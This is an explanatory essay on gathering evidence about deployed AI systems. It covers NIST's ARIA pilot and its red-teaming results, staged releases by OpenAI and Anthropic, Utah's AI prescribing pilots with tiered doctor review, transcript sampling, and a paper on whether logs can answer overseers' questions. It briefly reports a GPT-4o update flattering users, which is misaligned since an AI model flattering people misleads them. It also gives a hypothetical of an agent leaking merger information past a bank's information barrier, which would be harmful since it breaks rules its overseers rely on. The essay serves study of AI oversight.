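The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of evidence in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what a system can do, red teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing examines ordinary use.

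Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot had three tasks. One was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals around someone's dietary needs and to plan a trip without inventing facts.

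Field testers first chatted about any subject they liked. They then used an application for its task until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. Red teamers also got a question about harmful results outside the assigned task, which let them report faults NIST hadn't anticipated. Seven annotators assessed 508 of the conversations.

NIST (2025) converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples. The scores can be compared only within a row.

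| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Annotators' view of field tests | Users' view of field tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Fixed prompts made the travel planner and the television guide look safer than they did in ordinary use, and the meal planner look riskier. The meal planner may have looked riskier because its prompts were requests for a July 4th barbecue for a vegetarian, then for somebody with nut allergies, then with the food as raw as possible. Few real users would make all of these requests in one conversation.

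Users rated the television guide as riskier than the annotators did. They scored it 0 for spoilers but 5 each for being unhelpful, being incomplete and leaving them dissatisfied. A judge that checked only for spoilers would have passed those conversations. These scores all fall on exact steps of the questionnaire's scale, so they may come from very few people, or NIST may have used medians.

The annotators couldn't always tell from reading whether an application had broken its rules. They chose "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 answers to that question (15%). Some of these cases might need outside evidence. For example, nobody can tell from a transcript whether the bus a travel planner recommends runs on Sundays.

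NIST designed field testing partly to find out who these conversations help or harm. In the pilot, NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but not whether they did. A short follow-up survey a week later would provide some of that missing information. NIST also said it was still working on how to measure the uncertainty in its scores.

Other developers can use evidence from such programmes only if someone publishes it. In a separate two-day red-teaming exercise under ARIA, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading systems misbehave. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported that NIST had not released the results.

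### Releasing in stages

After testing a new version itself, a company can offer it to volunteers, then to a small share of ordinary users, and wait before releasing it more widely. OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods, which it calls soak periods, for any change that might make Claude less capable in exchange for something else, such as speed.

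Volunteers are useful because they have agreed to look for faults. Suppose a fault spoils one session in 1,000, and one in 100 affected users reports it. The company needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. If volunteers report half the faults they meet, 6,000 sessions are enough. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, so they may not be confused by what confuses a beginner.

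The waiting period should be longer for problems that arise from things people do less often. OpenAI concluded within three days that its GPT-4o update was flattering people. But the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and a one-afternoon trial might have included few such sessions, even with many participants.

Some users should stay on the old version during the wait, for comparison. Anthropic's three changes reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company might have separated them sooner if it had been able to match each complaint to the changes that user had received. The comparison also needs a measure suited to the fault, unlike the approval ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

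### Feedback that engineers can use

Anthropic gave much of the credit for finding the Claude Code faults to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. A useful report includes the version, the settings, the request, the response and what the user expected. The user has to supply only what they expected, because the product can attach the rest automatically with their permission.

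Such records can also connect complaints that seem unrelated. Some Claude Code users said the tool had become forgetful, while others said they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the deletion bug caused both. Each time the bug removed old reasoning, the system had to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

Feedback channels miss people who don't notice a fault and people who leave without complaining, and silence is hard to interpret. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it added notices and made the setting easier to change, but most users kept the default. If other customers hadn't complained, the company could have taken this as approval.

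Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changed the system prompt. Most of this work happens inside the company, so outsiders could check it only if Anthropic published test records or described a change that the new process had stopped.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. Patients give some health information and family history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can prescribe only preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

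ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a second stage, covering about 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day.
3. From then on, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

A reviewing doctor who never meets the patient probably has much the same photographs and answers as the AI, and so mainly adds experience and the chance to ask another question. A doctor in the room with the patient could also feel for lumps under the skin or notice that the patient was unsure about a medicine they were taking.

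Prescription refills are a clearer example of missing evidence. In another Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to handle refill requests. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI system can't. Utah's refill pilots let pharmacists refer any AI-generated refill to a doctor at the company, so a pharmacist with extra evidence can use it.

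In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works. Its letter included no figures for how often doctors do all this when they approve a refill. The state kept the pilot going, and a working group from the board now discusses new proposals with officials, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

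Utah usually requires a system to agree with its reviewing clinicians at a set rate before it can move to lighter checks. Legion Health's refill pilot needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state also tightened the rule for Doctronic. Originally, the whole pilot could move on after 250 filled prescriptions of any kind. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so good results with common drugs can't make up for too few cases with rarer ones.

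Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. High agreement is weaker evidence if the doctors saw the recommendation first, as they apparently do in the pilot's first stage. Nolla could ask each doctor to write down a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. That would add a few minutes per patient and give Utah an independent test set of 100 cases.

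The patient numbers are also small for finding rare harms. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among 500, and the doctor would still have to notice it. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, had already objected that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. Weekly samples can show whether a system is getting worse overall, but they don't protect patients whose prescriptions nobody reviews.

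The weekly check-in with patients is perhaps the most useful part of the acne pilot. If the treatment isn't working, the patient moves to a clinician. The patient's skin hasn't yet responded when the treatment is prescribed, so even a perfect review of the photographs couldn't supply this evidence. The check-in likely misses evidence from patients who stop answering, some of whom may have stopped because the treatment irritated their skin.

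The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to send the state monthly reports, which include any outcomes it has observed. It also allows state-approved outside auditors to receive patient data without names. Outside auditing matters because a company that checks its own system has a reason to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

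The older Doctronic pilot suggests what such reports contain. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Doctors were still approving every request. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

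### Reading transcripts and following up

Once a system is in general use, people should regularly read a random sample of whole conversations, along with the logs of what the system did. At ten minutes each, 100 conversations take about 17 hours. It helps if readers describe any problem in their own words before choosing a category, in case the rubric has no category for it, as happened with the coffee-ordering agent.

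A transcript doesn't show what happened after the conversation. To find out, a developer can contact users a few days later or check existing records. The furniture shop could count how many customers returned a table within a month of getting a reply about repairs, and compare that with returns among customers who got a differently worded reply.

Surveys are a poor substitute for records when few people answer. Suppose the shop writes to 1,000 customers, 200 reply and 20 report a problem. That is 10% of the replies, but if the shop knows nothing about the other 800, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The shop would probably learn more by phoning a random 50 of those who didn't answer than by sending another 1,000 emails. Follow-up also needs users' consent, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

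### Records that can answer the question

All of this depends on keeping the right records, and a developer can't always tell in advance which those are. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) proposes starting from the questions an overseer will have to decide. Under its *evidentiary-adequacy criterion*, a record can answer a yes-or-no question about specific events only if it identifies the legally relevant type of each event and shows how the events are related.

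Suppose one AI agent at a bank reads confidential documents about a merger, and another sends a message to the trading desk. The bank allows both actions, but it would be against the rules for the message to use information from the documents. A basic log records both actions and the bank's permission for them, but not whether information passed between them. Neither a person nor an AI judge could tell from that log whether anyone broke the rules.

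The paper applies the criterion to four questions:

| Question for the overseer | What a basic log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled system? | Whether the data was protected and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the message drew on the restricted source |
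| Did the agent have valid authority? | Whether someone had granted it, limited it or withdrawn it by then |

Making a log tamper-proof shows that nobody altered it, but fills none of these gaps because it can't add information that was never recorded. The paper makes the same point about the EU's AI Act, under which a company could meet the duty to keep logs and still be unable to show that a person could have stepped in.

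The criterion doesn't cover questions about overall patterns, such as whether a system is fair. Records also can't capture everything, because an employee may read something on one screen and type it into another, or an AI summary may not preserve where its facts came from. Someone also has to label the data, and the labels can be wrong.

The paper includes a plan to test the criterion with three panels of experts. The first would get a basic log, the second would also get a record of where information came from, and the third would get both with legal labels added. Each expert would answer yes, no or "cannot determine". The paper reports no results because recruitment had not started when it was published.

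Even a successful test might not show much. The first panel's log is designed to leave out the information needed for the answer, so those experts should do badly unless they can guess from context. The paper also raises the possibility that companies' existing records already contain the necessary labels and links, which would make the criterion trivial in practice. A more useful first step might be to take logs from systems already in use and count how many of an overseer's questions can be answered from them.
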